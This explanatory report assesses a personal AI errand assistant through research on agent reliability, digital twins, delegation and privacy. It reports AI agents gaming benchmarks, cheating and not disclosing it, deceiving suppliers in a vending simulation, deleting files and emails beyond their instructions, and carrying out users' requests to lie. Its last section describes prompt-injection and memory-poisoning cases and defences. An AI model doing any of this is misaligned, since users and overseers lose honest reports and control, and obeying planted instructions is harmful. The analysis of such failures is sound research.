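Bhosale and colleagues also report how often an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts and how often it succeeds every time. The second measure is closer to what a user experiences, because users can't pick the best of three phone calls. If every attempt had the same independent 49% chance of success, an agent would succeed at least once in three attempts 87% of the time, but on all three only 12% of the time. Real scenarios differ in difficulty, which brings the two figures closer together, but an agent that scores well on the first measure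 can still fail often enough to frustrate users.

The failures usually start small. The summary of a talk scheduled for this month, QCon AI's *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (2026), describes small distortions in a conversation that later lead to wrong tool calls. In an example from Sierra, an agent mishears a caller's name. It then has to ask for the spelling, get the letters right and use the corrected name when it next tries to verify the account, and it can fail at any of these steps. Agents also commonly fail by doing too little. In DuplexWorld, agents that fell further short of the work a task required succeeded less often, with a strong correlation of −0.85.

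In all of these tests, the AI agent answers for the company and can change its records, whereas Haven would be the customer, so they test the wrong role for judging Haven. The customer's job is easier in some ways, since Maya's assistant only has to ask for a label and doesn't need to know the shop's rules. But it may have to get through a phone menu, wait on hold and persuade a clerk who would prefer to speak to Maya. τ-voice and DuplexWorld both use a language model to play the customer, but only to test the agent, and their headline results don't include the model's scores as a customer.

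The assistant may also find another AI at the other end. Starlink's call centre takes 20,000 calls a day with Grok Voice, and about 70% end without a human stepping in, according to company figures that 杨 reports. (A call that ends without a human isn't necessarily one that solved the problem.)

The website half of the errand needs a different kind of test, such as OSWorld, in which an agent operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard, and a program checks the result. OSWorld now has a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, and a successor, OSWorld 2. A high score would be a good sign that an agent could complete the returns form, though live shop sites add obstacles such as login codes and bot checks. None of these tests covers an errand that runs from a text message through a mailbox and a web form to a phone call, so no published score measures how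 often the whole chain succeeds.

Some scores may also be too high because agents cheat. The US standards agency NIST found that agents had solved some test tasks using information they would not have in a real situation. The problem is common enough that Wilson (2026) devoted a podcast episode, *What I learned from cheating clankers*, to how agents game benchmarks. Its show notes include both versions of OSWorld.

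### Models that cheat, and why the choice of model matters

Cheating matters more to users when agents do it on ordinary tasks than in exams. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a test of how often agents cheat on such tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, told to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

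| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Their makers include Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Small differences in the table mean little, since Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. But no plausible margin of error would explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

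This matters for any assistant that spreads its work over many models, as Hello Haven says Haven does. Suppose the orchestration layer sends 90% of errands to a model that cheats 0.8% of the time and the other 10% to one that cheats 62.8% of the time. The overall rate would be about 7%, with the second model responsible for nearly nine-tenths of the cheating. An orchestration layer that picks models by price and speed alone could easily produce this split without anyone intending it. The rates for real errands are probably lower than Gray Swan's, since many errands offer no tempting shortcut, but some do. For example, if a shoe return form waives the $6 fee for faulty goods, an agent could save Maya the fee by falsely ticking "faulty". Hello Haven hasn't said which models handle which tasks.

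A model with a low score on Gray Swan's test may still be dishonest with shops. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model gets $500, a vending machine and a year to make as much money as it can. All three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about the terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Telling a model to make as much money as it can puts more pressure on it than telling it to return a purchase. But an assistant that haggles over a refund is in a similar position to the models in the simulation, and it speaks on its user's behalf.

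The user also can't rely on asking the agent what it did. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not disclose it when asked. This is a good reason for the software to keep a log that the model can't edit, and to base the report to Maya on that log as well as on the model's own summary.

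User complaints give some idea of what goes wrong outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model sorted them, and nobody has verified the events. About 43% involve overeagerness, 17% destructive actions and 2% unauthorised communication. About 79% did little or no lasting damage, while 3.4% were severe. These percentages aren't failure rates, because people post about disasters more readily than about uneventful use, and the published reports come from places where programmers gather. The reports do support having agents ask for confirmation before they delete or send anything.

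### Does it save people time?

An assistant can be useful without being very reliable, provided its failures are easy to see. Suppose the shoe return would take Maya 15 minutes on her own or 2 minutes of texting with the assistant, and a failed attempt takes her another 20 minutes to sort out. At a 78% success rate, she spends 6.4 minutes on average, and the assistant saves her time as long as fewer than 65% of attempts fail. A failure she doesn't hear about is much worse, because she misses the deadline and loses the $84.

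The best experimental evidence concerns email. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month experiment at 66 large firms, which gave randomly chosen workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Those who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 31%. The average saving across everyone with access, including people who hardly used it, was 1.3 hours a week, which is the better guide to what happens when a company simply hands out such a tool.

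*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, a companion paper by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), reports a smaller saving of half an hour a week on reading email, and documents finished 12% faster. Workers with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as their colleagues, and somewhat sooner, so they don't seem to have saved time by leaving emails unanswered. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but random assignment and automatic activity records leave less room for bias than a customer survey would.

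The experiment ended in 2024 and tested a tool less capable than a current agent. It is most relevant to Haven's inbox triage and drafting. Dillon and colleagues found no significant change in the time workers spent in meetings. They explain that workers changed habits they could change alone, but not those that required coordination with others. Returns and phone calls also depend on other people, so the email result may not apply to them.

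Addante built Haven for a different reason. For someone whose ADHD weakens executive function (the mental skills for planning, starting and finishing tasks), the benefit of handing over a return might be that it gets done at all, and hours saved on email wouldn't measure that. There appears to be no published controlled trial of an AI assistant that runs errands for adults with ADHD.

The idea is plausible, since sending a text is a much smaller first step than finding an order number and a returns form. But the assistant also creates small tasks for Maya, who still has to answer the confirmation, print the label and get the parcel to the post office by 2 October. A person who leaves shoe returns unfinished may also leave the assistant's texts unanswered.

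## How closely can an AI stand in for a particular person?

A literal digital twin of Maya would answer, choose and write as she would, and change its mind when she did. Uare.ai comes close to promising this in *Uare.ai Raises $10.3M to Build the Future of Individual Artificial Intelligence*, which describes software that "reasons and responds as they would". Hello Haven promises less, though some of its chores also depend on predicting what Maya wants.

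A good memory isn't enough to make that prediction. An assistant may have a record that Maya hates early starts and once paid $60 extra to avoid a layover, and still be unable to tell whether she would pay $90 this time, with her son along. Those facts narrow the plausible answers, but the assistant has to guess how she would weigh them. Maya may not have a settled answer herself, which is why people in the better experiments answer the same questions twice.

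### Two hours of interview

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an AI voice interviewer to question 1,052 US adults for about two hours each on their life stories and views. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a widely used questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and played five economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5, in the current version of the study) one participant's responses, except the answers to be scored, and told it to answer as that person would. They also dropped survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

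| Source of the answer | Matches the person's own answer | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column is normalised accuracy. The reason for dividing is that people contradict themselves, so it seems unfair to expect a twin to match Maya more often than she matches herself. (Strictly, self-consistency isn't a ceiling. If someone gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two of her own answers agree 82% of the time, but always predicting the first is right 90% of the time.)

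An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was a normalised score, not a rate of agreement. Normalising also raises the scores of simple methods. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins given only demographics scored 0.74 in the earlier results, and in the current ones, giving everybody the most popular answer scores 75%. In the raw figures, which are easier to interpret, the interview and surveys together raised the score 12.4 points above that of demographics alone, closing about two-thirds of the gap to people's own consistency.

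Some of the model's accuracy comes from looking up answers. The interviews contain the answer to about one scored question in ten and give a basis for inferring about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. Removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. This is mildly encouraging for an assistant that has to learn about its user from fragments of email, though people rarely explain their lives in email as they do in an interview.

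The model was worse at predicting people's choices in the games. Park and colleagues measured the distance between predicted and actual choices on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and surveys added, while predicting the sample average for everyone gave 0.28. People's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again two weeks later. The added detail about a person therefore didn't help the model predict how that person would share money or trust a partner with it. The simulated players stayed too close to the choice that earned the most. When an assistant spends its user's money or haggles over a refund, its decisions resemble these games more than a survey.

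### Accurate on average, poor at telling people apart

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public dataset for building digital twins. It covers 2,058 Americans, who answered 500 questions and later answered 88 of those questions again. On an accuracy measure that gives partial credit for near misses, the twins scored 71.7%, the people themselves 81.7% and random guessing 59.2%. The twins' normalised score, which divides their accuracy by the people's own, is 88%, compared with 72% for random guessing.

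Some of the twins' errors were almost all in the same direction. Participants were asked whether they would take a vaccine that had a 5% chance of killing them, to protect against a flu that killed 10% of those who caught it. About 45% of the people refused, but only 4% of the twins did, so a person who refused was very likely to have a twin that accepted.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. They compared twins that had all 500 answers with simpler versions:

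| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy measures how close each twin's answer is to its owner's. The correlation measures whether the twins of people who score high also score high, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect one. Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins given only demographics answer 3 for both, so each is off by one. Twins given the full record answer 3 and 5, so each is still off by one, but their answers now put the two people in the right order.

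A twin can just as easily achieve high accuracy without using any information about the individual. Suppose that 80 of 100 travellers prefer an aisle seat. A twin that books the aisle for everyone is right 80% of the time, but the other 20 travellers get the wrong seat on every trip.

The real twins behaved somewhat like this. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, so some users would get a less accurate twin than the average suggests.

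A successor study, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), used 12 experiments from the same dataset, each of which compared two groups. The researchers subtracted each group's average and tested whether the twins' answers predicted who was above it and who was below. The median correlation was 0.028. In one experiment, which described the same options as either gains or losses, the wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, a fairly close match. But the correlation for individuals was 0.003, so shuffling the twins among the participants would have barely changed how well they predicted individual differences.

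Those 12 results come from GPT-4.1-mini, an old and small model. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232. Better use of the data helps a little. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), reorganising each person's survey history raised a small model's rate of exact matches from 57.3% to 62.3%.

Park and colleagues have the strongest opposing evidence. With the interview and surveys, their model gave answers that matched the real person's 73% of the time and a generic simulation's 64% of the time, the reverse of the pattern in the mega-study. They used a newer model and richer material, and they scored attitudes and life circumstances, while the mega-study used many unfamiliar tasks. Most likely, twins do well on questions close to something the person has already said and badly on new choices. If so,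 a twin would be better suited to placing repeat orders than to deciding which invitations to turn down.

An assistant that learns from a person's messages may also fail to capture what distinguishes that person from others. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their writing. Many models kept their average error low by predicting scores close to those typical of the population, and only GPT-4 showed fairly convincing signs of responding to the individual.

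Whether a twin can keep up with its owner's changes of mind remains mostly untested. *AI YOU Town* (2026) argues that a personal twin, unlike a fictional character, has to model preferences that evolve, but two weeks between tests is too short for preferences to change much. A twin's opinions can also shift when its owner's haven't. *TwinVoice* (2025) found that models copied surface style well but failed to keep opinions stable or recall memories consistently.

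### A delegate can ask

One reply is that none of this need trouble a delegate, because a delegate can ask. A good secretary books the obvious flights and checks the rest with her employer, rather than simulating his taste. People seem to want the same arrangement from software. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults on 45 scenarios from work and daily life, and their written answers favoured AI that does much of a task while the person keeps approval or the final say.

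The reply is right about what an assistant needs to be, but it works only if the assistant can tell when it is guessing. A model that drifts towards the typical answer may not detect any uncertainty, so Maya's assistant could book the aisle seat without checking whether Maya wanted it.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on when to act and when to ask. In one scenario, the user says, "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." Moving a file to the trash is reasonable, but deleting it permanently probably requires asking first. The models first judged proposed actions, choosing whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They were then given 48 of the same scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a way to ask the user questions.

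Every model checked with its user less often when it had to do the work than when it was asked what it would do. The rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including that in the second, nobody showed the model a proposed action or mentioned permission. But the second setting is closer to an errand, so a model that gives sensible answers about when it would check with its user may still not check while running one.

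The models also became 17 to 63 percentage points less willing to take an action when it couldn't be undone, but most of them hardly changed when other people would see the result. Both features should matter, and the weak response to the second is a problem for an assistant that sends email to other people.

The three models that Pochampally tested did far better with written rules, getting between 97.3% and 100% of decisions right when a policy settled the answer. "Ask me before you spend more than $50" is therefore a much safer instruction than "use your judgement". The exact rates may not hold for real inboxes, because the scenarios were short and invented, and the human judgements used for comparison came from three computer-science students.

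Questions also take up the user's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats them as competing for it, so a question the agent could have answered itself may delay one that only the user can answer. Its model lets the agent keep searching while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. A hurried reply may also fail to settle the question. In Pochampally's test, a plain "yes" led to action after 97.5% of simple permission questions but only a third of questions about timing.

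Suppose a question takes one minute of Maya's time and a wrong guess takes twenty. Guessing then saves her time on average only if the assistant is more than 95% sure of her answer. No twin in these experiments comes near that accuracy on survey questions. Many errands are more predictable than opinions, but the assistant hardly needs a twin for those.

### What people ask a machine to do for them

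Delegating can also change how the user behaves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people report ten die rolls and paid them from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest.

Other participants instructed a machine to report for them. About 75% asked for honest reports when they had to specify what it should report for each number, and about half did when they chose example data to train it. Only about 15% chose full accuracy when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The researchers attribute this to vague goals, which let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. The pattern was similar whether participants had to delegate or chose to.

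In a further experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, much as they would when texting an assistant. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked no more of it from machines than from human agents. Across the die-roll task and a tax task, human agents carried out roughly 25–40% of instructions for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

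Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones vary widely in how often they cheat. *CheatBench* (2026) compared nine agents and found that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least often, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 most often, at 77.9%. Reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it. Köbis and colleagues got similar results with warnings. The most effective was a flat prohibition that named the specific lie and came at the end of the user's instructions, but users can't write one in advance for every task.

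In the shoe return, "tell them the shoes are too small" is close to specifying the report, and "get me as much of the $84 back as you can" is close to setting the profit dial. An assistant that encourages the second kind of request may lead an honest user to act more dishonestly, and she may never learn what it told the shop. The experiment's stakes were at most 60 cents, so it is weak evidence of how people would behave with $84 or a reputation at risk. In the tax task, however, the lies took money from the Red Cross.

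### Messages in the user's name

A draft in Maya's voice has to convince people who know how she writes. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested whether models could imitate an ordinary person's style from a few writing samples, including emails, and concluded that they still struggled. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) cites work in which human readers failed to detect the imitation. Programs that verify authorship were harder to fool and caught simple attempts with GPT-4o, but more strategic attacks fooled them up to 78% of the time.

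Most recipients don't look for signs that AI wrote a message. In two experiments with more than 1,300 Americans, described in The Conversation, Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar showed people AI-generated messages such as an emailed apology. Readers who knew that AI had written the message called the sender lazy or insincere. Readers who were told nothing about the author were as favourable as those who believed a person had written it. Heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than anyone else. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found much the same with public posts, where readers could barely tell which ones AI had altered and assumed a human author when in doubt.

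The penalty makes sense if people treat a message as evidence about its sender, as when an apology shows that the sender took the trouble to apologise. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested this with hypothetical apologies and accusations, and found that an AI label made a message less informative about the sender's moral character. If so, Maya should face little penalty for using AI to request a shipping label, because nobody judges her character by it, but the penalty for a condolence note could be considerable.

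*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust, even among those who already suspected it. A user who cares only about appearances therefore has a reason to keep quiet and hope nobody finds out, even if the law requires disclosure.

Undetected AI help also changes how readers see the sender. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political issues, then edit AI versions until these reflected their views. About 10,000 other people rated both without knowing which was which. When they used AI, the writers seemed more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100), more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5) and less angry. They also seemed better educated and richer. The least confident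 writers changed most, so people sounded more alike.

Many of the writers said they would object to changes like these, yet they preferred the AI paragraph to their own 63% of the time. They edited it only 23% of the time, and warning them about the distortions in a follow-up experiment made no reliable difference. Having Maya approve messages before they are sent is therefore a weaker safeguard for tone than for a price or a date, which she can check at a glance. The distortion was about twice as large when the model worked from bullet points as when it rewrote the writer's full paragraph. An assistant that turns "tell her I can't make it" into a warm four-line email has even less of Maya's wording to preserve.

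## What happens to the user's data, and how could an outsider misuse the assistant?

An assistant has to read Maya's mail to draft a reply in her voice or find her shoe order, and much of that mail is about other people. For example, her brother Daniel might email that he starts chemotherapy on Monday, can't come to the birthday dinner and doesn't want their parents to know yet.

### Where one email goes

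Maya's mail provider holds the original message. The connector copies it to the assistant company's servers, which may also keep it in logs and backups. A memory graph like Zep's would keep the message too, along with facts such as Daniel's illness. The software sends the text to a language model, usually on another company's computers, once to extract those facts and again to draft Maya's reply. If Maya then asks the assistant to move the dinner, it edits her calendar. A note reading "moved because of Daniel's chemo" would be visible to everyone who shares that calendar, possibly including their parents.

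Deleting the email from her mailbox would remove only one of these copies:

| Place | What it holds | After Maya deletes the email |
|---|---|---|
| Mail provider | The original | Disappears, usually after some weeks in the trash |
| Assistant's servers | A working copy, logs and backups | Remain until the company deletes them |
| Memory graph | The message and the facts taken from it | Remain unless the software also checks for deletions |
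| Outside model company | The prompt and the model's reply | Remain for as long as the contract allows |
| Calendar app | Whatever the assistant wrote there | Remains until someone edits the entry |

This is how such systems usually work, and Haven's own data path may differ.

### What "I don't share it" could mean

In a May copy of its App Store listing, Hello Haven describes users' data as "always encrypted, never sold, never used to train anyone else". It then makes a broader claim: "I don't sell it. I don't share it. I don't train on it."

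"Always encrypted" probably means the company scrambles data in storage and in transit. But an ordinary language model can't work on scrambled text, so the software has to unscramble Daniel's email before each prompt. This kind of encryption protects against a stolen disk or a tapped connection, but much less against an employee with access to the running system or an attacker who has taken over the assistant.

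Hello Haven's promise not to share users' data is harder to keep with a product that draws on more than 500 models and technologies. Many leading models run only on computers that their makers or cloud partners control, so using them means sending text to those companies, which most people would call sharing. Hello Haven could avoid this by running open-weight models on its own machines, but it is unlikely to do that for all 500.

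Companies often use "share" more narrowly, treating a model provider as a "subprocessor", a contractor that may handle the data only on their instructions. *AI Subprocessors*, a page from another software company, Twism, names Anthropic as one. Twism's contracts limit how long these providers keep data and bar the model providers from training their general-purpose models on it. If Hello Haven has similar contracts, "I don't share it" would mean that no outside company may use Daniel's email for its own purposes.

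California's privacy law defines "sharing" even more narrowly, as passing personal information to another company for targeted advertising across sites and apps. A company could truthfully deny sharing data in that sense while sending every email to ten model providers.

Haven probably uses outside model providers as contractors, since that is compatible with both its use of outside models and its promise not to train on user data. Users would still be more exposed than the slogan suggests, because data could leak from any provider, and each may keep it for a different period. The separate privacy policy linked from the listing should settle the point. A useful policy would list the providers, their retention periods and what happens to the data if the company changes hands.

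The listing also has a privacy label, which Apple requires and developers fill in themselves. Hello Haven declared that it may collect location, contact details, user content, identifiers, usage data and sensitive information, all linked to the user's identity. Apple's "sensitive information" category includes religion, sexual orientation, disability and pregnancy. Collecting this data doesn't contradict the promises, because collecting data isn't selling it, and an assistant could hardly know its user with much less. Hello Haven also declared that it doesn't track users across other companies' apps, which is consistent with "never sold".

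It doesn't list purchases or financial information, which Apple has separate categories for, so it would probably need updating if Haven now keeps a record of what people buy.

### People who never signed up

Hello Haven tells users that "Your data is yours." Daniel's diagnosis is part of Maya's data, but it is about him, and he hasn't agreed to anything. He probably doesn't know the assistant exists, so he can't ask to see the entry, correct it or have it removed.

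A memory graph adds to the risk Daniel took by emailing Maya. She could already have forwarded his email, and her mail provider scans it for spam. But she will forget most of what she reads, while the graph can keep a fact for years, link it to others about the same person and make it available to software that can take actions. It also affects many more people than just the users. If 2,100 people used an assistant and each corresponded with 200 others, their memory graphs could hold up to 420,000 entries about people.

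European data protection law exempts purely personal and household activity. That exemption covers Maya but not a company that processes the data for her, so Daniel could have a right to see or erase what the company holds about him. To answer his request, the company would have to search its users' private memories for him, and confirming that it had found something would reveal that someone he knows uses the product. In the United States, many state privacy laws apply only to companies above a certain size.

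An assistant could store health facts about other people only when its user asks. But it would then lack the information it needs to avoid dinner invitations on Daniel's treatment days, which a considerate person would remember to do.

### Private facts in the wrong setting

The assistant can cause harm by repeating what it remembers to the wrong person, even if its memory is well protected. Researchers often judge this by contextual integrity, the idea that sharing information should follow the norms of the setting where someone disclosed it. *PrivacyBench* (2025) adopts this as the goal for personalised assistants, rather than locking all data away. By that standard, Maya may know about Daniel's chemotherapy, but the restaurant may not.

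*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants reveal sensitive facts about users without stating them. The study gave five models invented memories that included signs of one sensitive condition, such as diabetes, pregnancy or money trouble. Each model then answered a routine message, for example about a hotel booking. A second model read only the message and the reply, and made three guesses about the user. The study counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without the sensitive facts. It subtracted the rate of correct guesses when those facts weren't in the memory from the rate when they were.

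| Model | Named outright, ordinary prompt | Named outright, privacy prompt | Could be inferred, ordinary prompt | Could be inferred, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 26.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 61.3% | 37.4% |

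The privacy prompt told the models to protect sensitive information. It barely reduced usefulness, since GPT-6.1 Sol met all of a task's requirements 94.8% of the time with the prompt and 95.1% without it. But the prompt was much better at stopping models from stating sensitive information plainly than from giving clues to it. A typical clue was a request for a mini-fridge for medication, when the model could have just asked whether the room had a fridge.

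These rates overstate the risk of a single email, because each model wrote five replies and a leak in any of them counted. The recipient was also a language model told to look for secrets, and few hotel clerks would be looking for them. Gemini 3.8 Flash was among the models that leaked least but had the highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, so a good score on one safety test doesn't mean a model is safe for every part of an assistant's work.

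An assistant with memory can also piece together a secret that nobody told it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another. Later, the assistant comes across a public directory that links the code to a counselling programme at a named clinic. Each record is harmless on its own, but together they show that the user is going to counselling there on that date.

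They built 288 such cases and ran them through six memory systems, all using the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write the answers. When given an ordinary later task, such as writing a message to a landlord's office, the assistant stated the full secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. Mem0's rate was 9.4%. When the model had the entire history in its prompt, the rate was 22.9%.

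The memory systems leaked less partly because they lost information. LangMem had the lowest leak rate, but the facts needed to state the secret reached the model in only 60% of its trials. The model was also weak, completing at most about a fifth of the tasks with any of the six systems, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how often a leading model would leak. Developers also face a more general problem, because a filter that checks each fact as the software stores it will find nothing wrong with a date or a code.

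Training a model to be more helpful can make it less discreet. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how such a model may volunteer details of an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A determined recipient can also learn more than a casual one. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), an attacker could sometimes work out that a particular memory had been in the prompt even though the reply never discussed it.

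### Emails that give orders

All of those leaks can happen when everyone involved is honest. An outsider can also cause them deliberately through prompt injection, by planting instructions in an email, web page or document that the model then follows. This works because a language model receives its user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text. Developers label each part and train models to ignore commands in the untrusted parts, but the training sometimes fails.

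The programmer Simon Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them makes data theft much harder. An assistant that reads only Maya's own notes never reads a stranger's instructions, and one that can't contact the outside world can't send her data to anyone. An email assistant has all three by design, and anyone who knows Maya's address can send it text.

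In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker only had to send an employee an email, which the employee didn't need to open. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the email along with confidential material and leak that material through a web address that loaded automatically. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and reported that no customers had been affected.

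OpenClaw is a closer parallel to a personal assistant. It is an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, and people connect it to their own email, files and messaging apps. In February, Koi Security checked 2,857 add-ons in its public marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, nearly all from one campaign to steal passwords and other data. Researchers also found a flaw, since fixed, that could give an attacker control of someone's agent if the person clicked a malicious link.

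These were mostly ordinary software attacks, but such attacks do more damage when the software already has access to the victim's accounts. A company that builds its own connectors avoids an open marketplace, but it holds all its users' access tokens in one place, which makes it an attractive target.

### False memories

A planted instruction normally has no effect after the conversation ends. But if it causes the assistant to store something, that entry can affect every later conversation in which the assistant retrieves it. In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a document could plant false facts in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, including that the user was 102 years old.

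Ordinary businesses have tried this as well. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that 31 companies had put hidden instructions behind links on web pages, such as "Summarize with AI" buttons. These told the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, so it is unclear how many changed an assistant's recommendations.

A fake newsletter could get Maya's assistant to store a new phone number for Harbour Dental. The assistant might not use the number until September, when she asks for a check-up. By then the prompt would contain the number but not the suspicious email it came from, and deleting the newsletter wouldn't help. A graph that records the source of each fact would let the software treat facts from strangers as unconfirmed. If one turned out to be false, the software could find everything else that came from the same email.

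### What the defences achieve, and what they cost

Narrow permissions are the simplest defence. In AgentDojo, a 2024 test by researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, agents did tasks such as handling email and paying bills while reading text that contained attacks. Without a defence, the strongest attack succeeded against GPT-4o about 58% of the time. When the model first had to choose the tools it needed and the software blocked the rest, the rate fell to about 7%, and the model completed no fewer tasks.

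But blocking unneeded tools doesn't help when the task requires a tool that an attacker could misuse, as in 17% of AgentDojo's test cases. Answering email is one such task. AgentDojo also tested a separate program that looked for injected text. It lowered the share of attacks that succeeded to about 8%, but raised so many false alarms that the share of tasks completed fell from 69% to 41%.

Confirmation is a good defence if the user pays attention. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding assistant approved 93% of permission requests, most of which were presumably harmless. Confirmation can also fail when the software doesn't enforce it. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told the AI agent OpenClaw to check with her before acting on her inbox, but in February 2026 it started deleting her emails anyway. By her account, it had condensed its long history to save space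 and lost her instruction. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

The most thorough defence separates untrusted text from commands. In CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the emails but has no tools, so it can only supply details the plan needs, such as a date or an address. The software tracks where each piece of information came from and can block an action such as sending Daniel's diagnosis to an address taken from a stranger's email.

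CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with these guarantees, while an undefended system completed 84%. The seven-point drop is modest, but the design has gaps. If a shop's email gives a false return deadline, the assistant will follow its plan correctly but use the wrong date. Open-ended requests are also difficult, since "do whatever my sister asks in her email" makes the email the source of the plan.

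Defences that rely on detecting or resisting malicious text have a worse record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A low attack success rate against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety.

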